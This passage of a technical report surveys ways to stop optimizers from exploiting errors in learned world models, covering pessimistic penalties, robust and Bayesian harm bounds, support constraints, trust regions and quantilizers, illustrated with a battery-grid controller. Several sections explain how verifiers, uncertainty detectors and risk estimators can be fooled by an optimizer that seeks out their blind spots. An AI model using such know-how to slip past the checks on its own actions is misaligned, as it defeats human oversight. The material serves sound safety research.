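The Doom experiment had the largest gap between the model and reality. Its model was trained only on random play and was at its worst when it was nearly deterministic. Its policy started with no skill and received no real observations during training. The robot policies started from human demonstrations and practiced in models trained on recordings of similar behavior. On average, this practice improved them in every comparison on LIBERO, RoboTwin and physical robots, except for the phone-packing robot, which rarely practiced the later stages.

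An improvement in a policy's real performance doesn't show that its predicted performance is correct. Suppose practice in a model raises a robot's real success rate from 40% to 70%, while its success rate in the model rises to 95%. The robot is much better than before, but a verifier that requires 90% success and relies on the same model would approve it even though it fails in 30% of real attempts.

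Most of the robot results are real success rates, which are what a robot's owner needs to know. For verification, researchers would have to publish both the real success rate and the rate inside the world model, for the same policy at several points in its training. Ha and Schmidhuber reported both results for the final policies in their Doom experiment, and Jiang and colleagues plotted both curves for WoVR.

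## Does assuming the worst where the model is uncertain prevent exploitation?

Pessimism means scoring a plan by a low estimate of its value, and lowering that estimate further where the world model is less certain. Most research on it comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. A learner that can experiment benefits from optimism about unfamiliar actions, because trying them produces the missing data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without new data, the same optimism leads to policies that confidently choose actions poorly supported by the data and then fail. An operator who must approve a grid schedule before it runs is in a similar position.

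### Why a valid lower bound works

Write L(π) for the pessimistic score of a policy π. Suppose this score never exceeds the policy's real value, so that L(π) ≤ J_world(π) for every policy the optimizer might consider. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest score. Then, for every other policy π,

J_world(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π).

The left-hand inequality holds because L is a lower bound, and the right-hand one because π̂ has the highest score. Errors in the model can no longer make a plan score above its real value, so the optimizer gains nothing by finding such errors. A longer search can only raise L(π̂), the guaranteed minimum, whereas under the optimizer's curse a longer search makes the overrating worse.

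The same holds for a pass-or-fail check. If the specification requires 30 minutes of backup power and a valid lower bound on a plan's reserve is 31 minutes, the plan meets the specification in reality.

Suppose an operator compares two charging schedules by daily profit, in thousands of pounds.

| | Ordinary schedule | Rapid switching |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 50 | 80 |
| Valid limit on the model's error | 4 | 60 |
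| Pessimistic score | 46 | 20 |
| Real profit | 48 | 30 |

Pessimism leads the operator to pick the ordinary schedule, which earns 48, instead of rapid switching, which earns 30. The 48 is also above the guaranteed 46.

If the operator believes the model's error for rapid switching is at most 15, rapid switching scores 65, so the operator picks it, expects at least 65 and gets 30. Any estimate above 34 would have prevented this, even though the actual error is 50. An error estimate can therefore be too low and still lead to the right choice, but nobody can tell in advance how far below the actual error it can safely be.

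An optimizer choosing between two plans would run into such a mistake only by bad luck, but one searching a million tends to find it, because the highest scores now go to plans whose errors exceed their estimated uncertainty. In the earlier example of a million actions, an uncertainty estimate that misses just ten of the 1,000 badly modeled actions hardly helps, because the optimizer almost always picks one of those ten.

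### The worst model in a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set 𝒫 of them and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π).

If the real transition model is in the set, the inner minimum is a valid lower bound. This is the condition that makes a set-valued world model a sound over-approximation. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the standard solution to two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. It calculates the value V of each state by repeating the update

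V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is a possible next state and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for what follows action a in state s.

This works because the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst case for each state and action is independent of all the others. On a real grid, heatwaves strain the batteries and cold spells raise demand. A rectangular set can allow a heatwave's battery failures in one minute and a cold spell's demand in the next, so the plan has to account for weather that never occurs. But allowing arbitrary links between states makes the problem intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes a type of set that links transitions across states through shared factors and can still be solved exactly. Its policies did better than those from a common rectangular set, both in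 the worst case and under the model's main estimate.

### Penalties and halts

For a large learned model, nobody can write down a set that surely contains the truth. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept a single learned model and lowered the reward wherever it might be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

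The derivation starts from an exact formula for the model's error about a policy. At each step of a model rollout, let G be how much more the policy would really earn from the next state the model predicts than from the one that would really follow. Then J_model(π) − J_world(π) equals γ times the discounted sum of G over the model's rollouts. Nobody can calculate G, because it depends on real values. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds the effective horizon h, so G is at most h times the share of probability that the model misplaces. If u is never smaller than that share, a penalty with λ = γh at least offsets the error at every step, and the penalized score is a lower bound on J_world(π).

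If u were the same δ everywhere, the total penalty would be γδh², as in the older form of the simulation lemma. Letting u vary improves on this, because a policy is then penalized only for the uncertain steps it takes. Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's real return is at least that of any other policy π, minus twice π's total penalty. The chosen policy should therefore do roughly as well as the policy that produced the recordings, since the model is accurate on the steps that policy takes.

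This derivation requires a severe penalty. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, λ is 99, so a possible error of 1% subtracts 0.99 from a reward that can't exceed 1. In practice, Yu and colleagues chose λ by hand. To estimate u, they trained an ensemble of several networks on the same recordings and took the largest standard deviation any of them predicted. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. If the estimate is too low, λ should be larger, but whoever sets λ has to know that.

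Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divided states and actions into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most δ. In the pessimistic model, the next state is

- HALT, if the state and action are unknown
- a draw from the learned model, if they are known.

HALT is an invented state that the policy can never leave, with a reward of −κ at every step. If κ is the largest loss any real step could bring, entering an unknown region scores as badly as the worst possible future, so the bound holds whatever happens there in reality. For example, if the detector flags rapid switching as unknown, the bound holds even if the model leaves out overheating.

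Errors in the known region can still make a policy look better than it is. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model has the starting situations right, a policy's pessimistic value can exceed its real value by at most 2γδh², where γ is the discount factor, δ is the model's error in the known region and h is the effective horizon. At a horizon of 100 steps, this limit is about 2 when δ is 0.0001. It rises to 198 when δ is 0.01, while the full range of possible values is only 200.

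The detector that Kidambi and colleagues used in practice was also an ensemble. It flags a state-action pair as unknown when any two networks' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold, so it misses errors that the networks share. Their method, MOReL, ends a rollout at the first uncertain step, whereas MOPO allows a policy to take a few such steps and return to familiar states.

### What the methods achieved

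Both groups used D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. A random policy scores about 0 on it and an expert about 100. Across 12 data sets, MOPO averaged about 37, compared with about 24 for the method it was built on, which has no penalty. The penalty helped on 11 of them. On the other, which held partly expert data from a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, while plain imitation of the recordings scored 112.

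MOPO policies could also depart from the recorded behavior. Yu and colleagues trained policies on recordings of a robot running, with a reward that also counted jumping. MOPO scored 4,017 and the unpenalized method 2,971, while the best recorded run scored 1,809 under the same reward.

MOReL averaged 64 on the same benchmark. Its more useful result for verification is that, on four tasks, each policy's pessimistic value never substantially exceeded its real value throughout training. Without the HALT state, real performance on three of the four tasks rose at first and could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps, as expected if the policy were exploiting errors in the model.

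These scores are now out of date. By 2024 a newer penalty method, MOBILE, averaged about 80 on version 2 of the data sets. But researchers still use the 2020 designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different training algorithm for use on physical robots. *WOMBET* (2026) subtracts a similar penalty while planning, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region, much as MOReL does.

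*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the robot method with penalties of several sizes. A larger penalty lowered the reward in the learned model and narrowed the gap between that reward and the reward in the simulator that stood in for reality.

The main drawback of pessimism is that it rejects unfamiliar plans that would have worked along with those that would have failed. If the batteries in the example had tolerated rapid switching and earned 75, the operator would still have chosen the ordinary schedule and given up 27. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues prove that when the best policy leaves the recorded region, no method that learns only from the recordings can always match it. Pessimism also needs at least one well-understood plan to fall back on, because a grid operator has to run something even when every plan scores badly.

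### Failure with a perfect model

If uncertainty penalties work by preventing model exploitation, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and keeping the rest of training the same. The uncertainty is then zero, so every penalty based on it is also zero.

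| Data set | MOBILE, learned model | Same training, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The cause was the length of the rollouts. To stop errors from compounding, these methods start from a recorded state and run the model for only a few steps. A separate network estimates the value of what comes later. Training corrects this estimate for each state that a rollout passes through, using the estimate for the state that follows. But some states can be reached only at the last step. No rollout continues from them, so their estimated values are never corrected. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. If the network overrates one, the policy learns to head for it, and the error spreads to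 the estimates for earlier states.

Several checks support this explanation. On one data set with a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates grew without limit. Rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to produce them, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. In a simple two-dimensional world, correcting the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, was enough to prevent the collapse.

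The remedy from Sims and colleagues, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate for the next state. This is also pessimism, but about the value estimate instead of the world model. With learned models, RAVL roughly matched the best penalty methods. Sims and colleagues suggest that the older penalties had worked largely by accident, because uncertainty about the model tends to be high in the same distant regions where edge-of-reach states lie.

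MOPO's lower bound still holds despite this result, because its proof assumes full-length rollouts. But the benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seemed, since a penalty that raises a score may be correcting the value network rather than the world model. Sims and colleagues also note that learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, so the benchmarks barely test cases where the model is badly wrong. MOReL's comparison of pessimistic and real values is less exposed to the value-network problem because its experiments used a different training algorithm, but none of these studies ran MOReL with the true dynamics.

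### Averaging over models instead

A Bayesian learner assigns each possible model a probability based on the recordings and looks for the policy with the best average value across the models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for combining this approach with long rollouts, which leave less for a value network to estimate.

The policy can also change its behavior as it learns which model is right. Suppose a familiar action earns 5 at each of 100 steps. A new action earns 10 at every step according to half the plausible models and 0 according to the other half. A worst-case planner stays with the familiar action and earns 500. An adaptive policy tries the new action once. If it earns 10, the policy continues and earns 1,000 in total. If it earns 0, the policy switches back and earns 495. The adaptive policy averages about 748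 across the models, compared with 500 for always using the new action, and it earns at most 5 less than the worst-case planner. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result by Ni and colleagues that adaptive policies strictly outperform fixed ones in simple problems of this kind.

If the probabilities are right, averaging also removes the optimizer's curse, for the same reason that shrinkage does. But as *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) acknowledges, the exact probabilities can't be obtained for complicated systems, so practical methods approximate them, often with an ensemble.

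Trying the new action once is a greater safety risk if the worst result is a blackout rather than a lost reward of 5, because the policy may not get to use what it has learned. Maximizing an average can also mean accepting a small chance of disaster in return for a large enough profit, unless the specification forbids it.

### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine Bayesian probabilities with worst-case caution. They assume that one of several theories of the world is correct. Nobody knows which one, so the safe course is to act on the theory that predicts the most harm among those that are still plausible.

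Their method for checking an action has five steps:

1. List the possible theories and give each a prior probability. Each theory predicts both the observations and the chance of harm.
2. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it.
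4. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives for the action.
5. Block the action if this probability exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee depends on the true theory staying on the list. Let P* be the true theory's prior probability. Observations can lower its probability for a while, but because they come from the true theory, one divided by its current probability never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a chance q of ever growing by a factor of 1/q. So with probability at least 1 − q, the true theory's probability never falls below qP*. If α is smaller than qP*, the theory then stays on the list, and the highest harm predicted by any theory on the list is at least the real harm at every step and for every action, even if the controller's choices affect what it observes.

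If there are three theories about rapid switching and the records contain no examples of it, the records can't distinguish between the theories, so each keeps its prior probability.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries tolerate it | 90% | 0.1% |
| Batteries wear out faster | 9.9% | 2% |
| Batteries overheat | 0.1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.35%, so a verifier that uses this average would allow the action under a limit of 1%. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability even if the overheating theory is true, α must be below 0.00005. All three theories then stay on the list, the bound on the chance of harm is 60%, and the verifier blocks the action.

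If nobody had listed overheating, the bound would have been 2%. If nobody had listed faster wear either, it would have been 0.1%, and the action would have passed. The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on that prior, which is hard to justify for a system as complicated as a grid.

A longer list of theories can make the verifier too cautious. If the data don't rule out a far-fetched theory that predicts disaster from ordinary charging, the verifier would block ordinary charging. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

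The method was tested on a game with ten actions. Each action has ten features, and a hidden list determines which features bring reward. The theories are the 1,024 possible lists, so the true one is always included. A reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game, which otherwise lasts 25 steps. With α close to zero, the method blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The 95% guarantee would again require α below about 0.00005, which would make the method overcautious.

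The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. One version of the check used the true theory but allowed a 10% risk per action, and there were still many explosions. Over 25 actions, that risk compounds to as much as 93%.

A real verifier would have to estimate the probabilities with neural networks, because the exact calculation is far too large. Its bound would then contain errors of its own, which an optimizer could select for. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

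## Can an optimizer be kept inside the region where the model was validated?

A pessimistic score penalizes an unfamiliar plan, but the plan can still win if the model predicts a high enough profit. A stricter rule forbids any plan that leaves the data's support, the set of situations and actions that the records cover, whatever profit the model predicts. If no operator ever switched the batteries rapidly, the rule bars the controller from doing so.

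This rule requires a reliable way to tell which plans are unfamiliar, but not an estimate of how wrong the model is about them.

### Using only recorded actions

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained controllers for a simulated hopping robot. The controllers used a network that estimated the value of each action directly, without a world model. The network could be wrong about unfamiliar actions in the same way a world model can.

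In one experiment, two copies of an algorithm learned at the same time from the same recordings, but only one copy chose the actions that were recorded. The other did much worse in every trial, because it could not correct its estimates by trying the actions it overrated.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to allow an action in a situation only if the records show it being taken there. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, one recording of each step is enough to predict it exactly, and the best policy under this rule does at least as well as the policy that made the records. It can do better by joining parts of different days, such as a cheap way to fill the batteries by noon on Monday and a profitable way to empty them on Tuesday evening. If results vary by chance, a finite set of recordings gives only estimates, and the exact guarantee is lost.

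A real controller rarely meets the same situation twice, so the practical version, BCQ, accepts actions that resemble recorded ones. A generative network proposes n such actions, another network adjusts each by at most a set amount, and a value network picks the best. With one proposal and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the recorded behavior. With unlimited proposals and adjustments, it becomes an ordinary search over all actions.

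The boundary therefore weakens as the number of proposals grows. Suppose the generative network proposes an unfamiliar action once in 1,000 draws. A set of 10 proposals will include such an action about 1% of the time, a set of 1,000 will include one 63% of the time, and a set of 10,000 almost always will. If the value network overrates unfamiliar actions, it will select one whenever the set includes one.

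In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, BCQ matched or beat the policy that generated its training data on every task. When the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, BCQ did much better than that expert. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, existing methods for learning from fixed data failed to outperform that policy.

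### Close to past behavior or anywhere within its support

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) argues that BCQ is too strict because it implicitly keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. The paper proposes restricting which actions a policy may use, but not how often it uses them.

Suppose a battery controller has three possible actions. Holding the charge earns £40, discharging slowly earns £60, and switching rapidly earns £30. The model is right about the first two but predicts £80 for rapid switching. In the records, operators held half the time, discharged slowly half the time and never switched rapidly.

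| Rule | Hold | Discharge slowly | Switch rapidly | Predicted profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | 50% | 50% | 0% | £50 | £50 |
| No restriction | 0% | 0% | 100% | £80 | £30 |
| Change at most ten percentage points | 40% | 50% | 10% | £54 | £49 |
| Use only recorded actions | 0% | 100% | 0% | £60 | £60 |

The ten-point rule does worse than copying the records because the optimizer uses all ten points for rapid switching. If it could use them only for recorded actions, the controller would discharge slowly 60% of the time and earn £52. The support rule lets the controller discharge slowly every time and earn £60.

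In the formal version, a policy may use an action in a situation only if the recorded policy chose it there with probability at least ε. If ε is 1% or less, an action that operators chose 1% of the time can become the only one the controller uses in that situation. If the model is wrong about that action, the error then affects every decision made there instead of one in 100.

Over many steps, the policy can also reach situations that are rare in the records. Kumar and colleagues give an upper limit on how much this can magnify errors, but the limit is very loose. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, ε is 1%, and the rarest situation reachable through permitted actions makes up one in a million of the recorded steps. The limit then allows errors to be magnified up to 98 million times.

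The practical method, BEAR, compares a few actions drawn from the new policy with a few that resemble the recorded ones. With only four or five of each, the comparison detects actions far outside the recorded range but is barely sensitive to how often each action occurs. BEAR limits the average difference across recorded situations, so a policy can exceed the limit in a few situations if it stays well below it in most.

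When trained on recordings from partly trained robot controllers, BEAR consistently did better than BCQ, which often did about as well as imitation. On recordings of random actions, BEAR did well and BCQ did poorly. Training without restrictions also often did well on the random recordings. Random behavior tries every action, so this result is expected if unfamiliar actions cause the failures.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced BEAR's rule with a limit on how far the policy could depart from the frequencies of actions in the recorded data. This limit did worse than BEAR's rule on two robots, even after careful tuning, but worked well on a third. BEAR's policies sometimes got worse during long training, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how to match the support reliably when actions have many dimensions.

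### Moving the boundary by measurement

A fixed boundary excludes good plans that nobody has tried. Engineers have a method for moving outward gradually, which Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted to design with cheap approximate models. The trust region is the area around the current design where the optimizer may rely on the model. Each round has four steps:

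1. Adjust the model so that its value and its slope are exactly right at the current design.
2. Find the design with the best predicted value within a set radius.
3. Measure that design and calculate r, the actual improvement divided by the predicted one.
4. Move to the new design if it is really better. Shrink the radius if r is low, typically below 0.10, and enlarge it if r is high, typically above 0.75.

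Suppose a grid operator's batteries switch twice an hour and the radius is two switches. The model predicts that four switches an hour will add £4,000 to daily profit, and a trial adds £3,600. Since r is 0.9, the operator adopts the new schedule and doubles the radius to four switches.

The operator then corrects the model at four switches an hour. The corrected model predicts that eight switches an hour will add another £8,000, but in the trial the batteries overheat and profit falls by £2,000. Now r is −0.25, so the operator goes back to four switches an hour and halves the radius to two, which limits the next trial to six.

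The operator discovered the overheating only because the trial used real batteries. Alexandrov and colleagues instead calculate the "actual" improvement with a detailed, computationally intensive simulation. If that simulation also omits overheating, the two models will agree, r will stay near one, and the radius will keep growing. Real trials reveal the error, but only after some batteries overheat. Finding an error this way may be acceptable when testing one battery on a bench, but not when testing a schedule that could black out a city.

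Alexandrov and colleagues prove that the method approaches a design that no small change would improve in the detailed simulation. The proof requires the real quantity to change smoothly, because only then is a model with the right value and slope accurate for small enough steps. A battery that shuts down at a certain temperature doesn't meet this requirement, and you can't predict the shutdown from the slope just below that temperature.

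The ratio also measures improvement rather than safety. Alexandrov and colleagues don't shrink the radius when a design turns out better than predicted, because they only need the model to find improvements. They note that general accuracy matters more when a design must also satisfy constraints. A grid operator would therefore have to compare predictions with measurements for voltage as well as profit.

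### Small changes to a policy

Reinforcement learning has a similar method for policies. In conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, the learner mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, extended their guarantee to other small changes. In its usual form, the guarantee is

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · D(π, π′), where C = 4γAh².

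Here π is the old policy and π′ is the new one. L estimates the new policy's value as if it faced the same situations as the old one, and D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any situation. A is the most any single action can gain or lose compared with the old policy, and h is the effective horizon.

The estimate L is exact when the policies are identical, and *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that it becomes more accurate as they get closer. A learner that maximizes the whole right-hand side therefore never makes its policy worse. But the permitted changes are tiny. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and A equal to 1, C is 39,600. If the estimated gain is 1, improvement is guaranteed only if D is below about 0.000025, which means changing less than 0.4% of the action probability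 in any situation.

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how much each step can change the policy, which allows larger steps. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that such steps usually improve the policy and bounds how much worse a single step can make it. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the underlying guarantee to training language models.

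Each step starts from the latest policy instead of the original one, so small changes can add up. If each step can change an action's probability by one percentage point, a controller can go from never switching rapidly to always doing so in 100 steps. This is less of a problem if the learner tests every new policy in the real world, because each policy then produces its own data. If the learner runs all 100 steps inside a world model trained on the original records, the guarantee applies only to performance in that model.

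### Short rollouts from real situations

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) restricts the rollouts instead of the policy. Its method, MBPO, starts each rollout from a situation that occurred in the real environment and runs the model for only k steps. A 1,000-step task can then provide thousands of short rollouts that have little time to drift from reality.

Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how much these rollouts can overestimate a policy's value. With r_max for the largest reward, it simplifies to

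J_world(π) ≥ J_rollouts(π) − 2 · r_max · h · [ h · ε_π · γᵏ + k · ε_m ].

ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the share of probability the model misplaces at each step. The first term in the brackets arises because the rollouts start from situations the old policy reached, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second comes from model errors and grows with every step.

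After k steps in the model, another step improves the limit as long as γᵏ is greater than ε_m/ε_π, where ε_m is the model error. If γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, it's best not to use the model at all.

These lengths depend on the model's error for the current policy, but the records can only be used to measure its error for the old one. When Janner and colleagues assumed the worst case for how this error grows as the policy changes, the best length was always zero. They then trained models on data from one policy and measured the models' errors as the policy changed. The error grew, but more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified short rollouts.

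The formula is useful for choosing a length but not as a safety guarantee. In the 69-step example, with rewards between −1 and 1, it allows an overestimate of about 1,690, even though the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200. Like the safe horizon, it also depends on an error that nobody can measure everywhere.

Short rollouts worked well in practice. On the hopping robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also compared a trained policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment. The two were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them.

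MBPO also keeps collecting real data with its latest policy, which keeps the starting situations and the model up to date. An operator with a fixed set of records lacks this protection, and short rollouts then create the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the length of each rollout to match, so the boundary depends on that estimate.

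### Detecting unfamiliar plans

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs finds the highest and lowest value of each quantity in the data and rejects any plan that goes outside these ranges. It would not have caught the transformer failure that Dalrymple imagined, because the data may include similar heatwaves and similar cloud, but never both at the same time.

More data can't cover all such combinations, because a grid has too many possible states. Many combinations are physically impossible, but an optimizer can search for the possible ones that nobody has recorded.

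A detector can instead measure a plan's distance from the records across all quantities at once, but ordinary variation in the other quantities can then hide a large change in one. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed quantities, each with a standard deviation of one. The squared distance between two ordinary records averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. If one quantity in a record is five standard deviations above its mean, the average squared distance from that record to the others is only about 224. A detector that rejects this record will also reject many ordinary ones.

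Learned detectors can account for which quantities matter, but they also make errors. *RENEW* provides some recent evidence on one such detector, disagreement between networks, which MOReL also uses. The experiment used models of simulated mazes, with each network trained on 500 recorded moves. The models then received 1,600 labels, each marking the more realistic of two predicted sequences. On 10 × 10 mazes, the models' average accuracy rose from 87.6% to 93.2% when the sequences started from random positions, and to 97.2% when they started mostly where the networks disagreed.

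Disagreement therefore helped locate errors. But the actions in these sequences were random, so the experiment didn't test whether an optimizer could find errors that all the networks share.

HaWMPO, the robot training method that gives less reward for doubtful video, comes closer to such a test because its policies trained against a learned detector, but the reported success rates don't show whether the detector became less accurate as the policies changed. To find out, researchers would have to keep a detector fixed, increase how much an optimizer searches, and check how many of the accepted plans fail in reality.

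### Failures inside the boundary

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar plans would accept a familiar action that rarely fails. Suppose operators have discharged a battery quickly 10,000 times without a failure. The true failure rate could still be about three in 10,000, because a rate that high would produce no failures in 10,000 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, a new plan that discharges a battery quickly once a minute would have about a 35% chance of at least one failure each day, if failures are independent.

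Repeating a familiar action can also make it dangerous. If operators rapidly discharged each battery only once a day, it always had time to cool. A controller that does this every ten minutes is still using an action found in the records, and if the records don't include battery temperature, each situation looks familiar too. The detector then accepts every step while the batteries get hotter than they have ever been.

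## How much does weaker optimization reduce exploitation?

In an earlier example, a verifier cleared 900,000 safe plans and, by mistake, ten unsafe ones. An optimizer that takes the most profitable cleared plan always takes an unsafe one. If the operator instead picks a plan at random from the most profitable 1% of the cleared plans, the chance of getting an unsafe one is about 0.11%.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this kind of limited search and called a system that uses it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer needs a reference distribution over plans, such as the schedules human operators would choose, weighted by how often they would choose each one. It ranks these plans by predicted value and draws one at random from the best fraction q.

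### Why the cost has a limit

Write D(a) for the probability of plan a in the reference distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The best fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer makes each plan in it 1/q times as likely and never picks the others. (A plan on the boundary may get a smaller increase.) So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. If each plan has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

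Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference distribution. If the operators' own schedules cause a blackout on one day in a million, the quantilizer's schedules cause one on at most one day in 10,000, no matter how badly the world model predicts blackouts.

The hidden cost can also be the amount by which the model overrates a plan. In that case, a small average error partly protects the chosen plan, which it couldn't do against a full optimizer. In the earlier example, the model is badly wrong about 1,000 of a million actions, and we can assume that the reference distribution picks every action equally often.

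| How the action is chosen | Chance it is badly modeled | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all actions | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| At random from the top 1% | 4% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 37% | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| At random from the top 0.01% | nearly 100% | 17.6 | 0.2 |
| The highest estimate | nearly 100% | 33 | 0.3 |

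As the search gets more selective, the predicted value keeps rising, while the true value rises and then collapses. An operator who sees only the predictions can't tell where the true value peaks.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on cost achieves a higher predicted value. If a rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, all the hidden cost could be in that plan. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the same problem affects a common compromise, maximizing a weighted sum of predicted value and similarity to human behavior, because such a rule can still settle on one plan that people would almost never choose.

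The proof fails if hidden costs can be negative, because hidden benefits in some plans could then mask large hidden costs in others. Carey shows that if the errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference distribution has a guarantee. An operator can avoid this problem by counting only overestimates as costs, but must then know their average size.

### Choosing separately at every step

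The limit applies to one draw, so the factors can multiply if a controller draws a new action at every step. Suppose operators discharge a battery rapidly in 10% of steps, chosen at random, and the battery fails only after ten rapid discharges in a row. The chance that the operators do this in any given ten steps is one in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks rapid discharge highest at each step will choose it every time, so the factor of 10 per step becomes a factor of 10¹⁰ over ten steps.

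This happens only when the harm depends on a sequence of actions. If each step's harm depended only on that step's action, the total expected harm would be at most ten times the reference's.

A controller can avoid the multiplication by drawing one plan for the whole day, which restores the factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) develops a version for policies, in which an unknown penalty in the reward replaces the hidden cost and a policy for the whole task must keep the expected penalty within a limit. Kosoy gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a policy, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. But a day from the top 10% of ordinary days may be only a little better than average, whereas picking a top-10% action every minute can produce a day unlike any the operators have seen.

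### Two ways to measure optimization pressure

The simplest measure of optimization strength is the number of candidates compared. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n plans from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The hidden harm of the chosen plan can't exceed the total hidden harm of all n candidates, so its expected hidden harm is at most n times that of a single plan drawn from the reference distribution. Best-of-100 therefore has the same upper bound on expected hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

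The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference distribution. For each plan, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it, then average over the plans that the new policy actually picks. A quantilizer makes its plans 1/q times as likely, so its divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 for q = 0.01. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

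which is about 3.6 for n = 100. The formula is exact if no two candidates ever tie. Best-of-100 has the lower divergence because it is less strict, and 37% of the time none of its candidates is in the top 1%.

A limit on divergence is much weaker than a limit on the number of candidates. Suppose the reference distribution causes a blackout once in a million plans. Best-of-100 can raise this to at most one in 10,000, but a policy limited only to a divergence of 3.6 could cause a blackout about 31% of the time. The divergence is an average of logarithms, so a millionfold increase in likelihood counts only three times as much as a hundredfold one.

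### Learned rewards that rise and then fall

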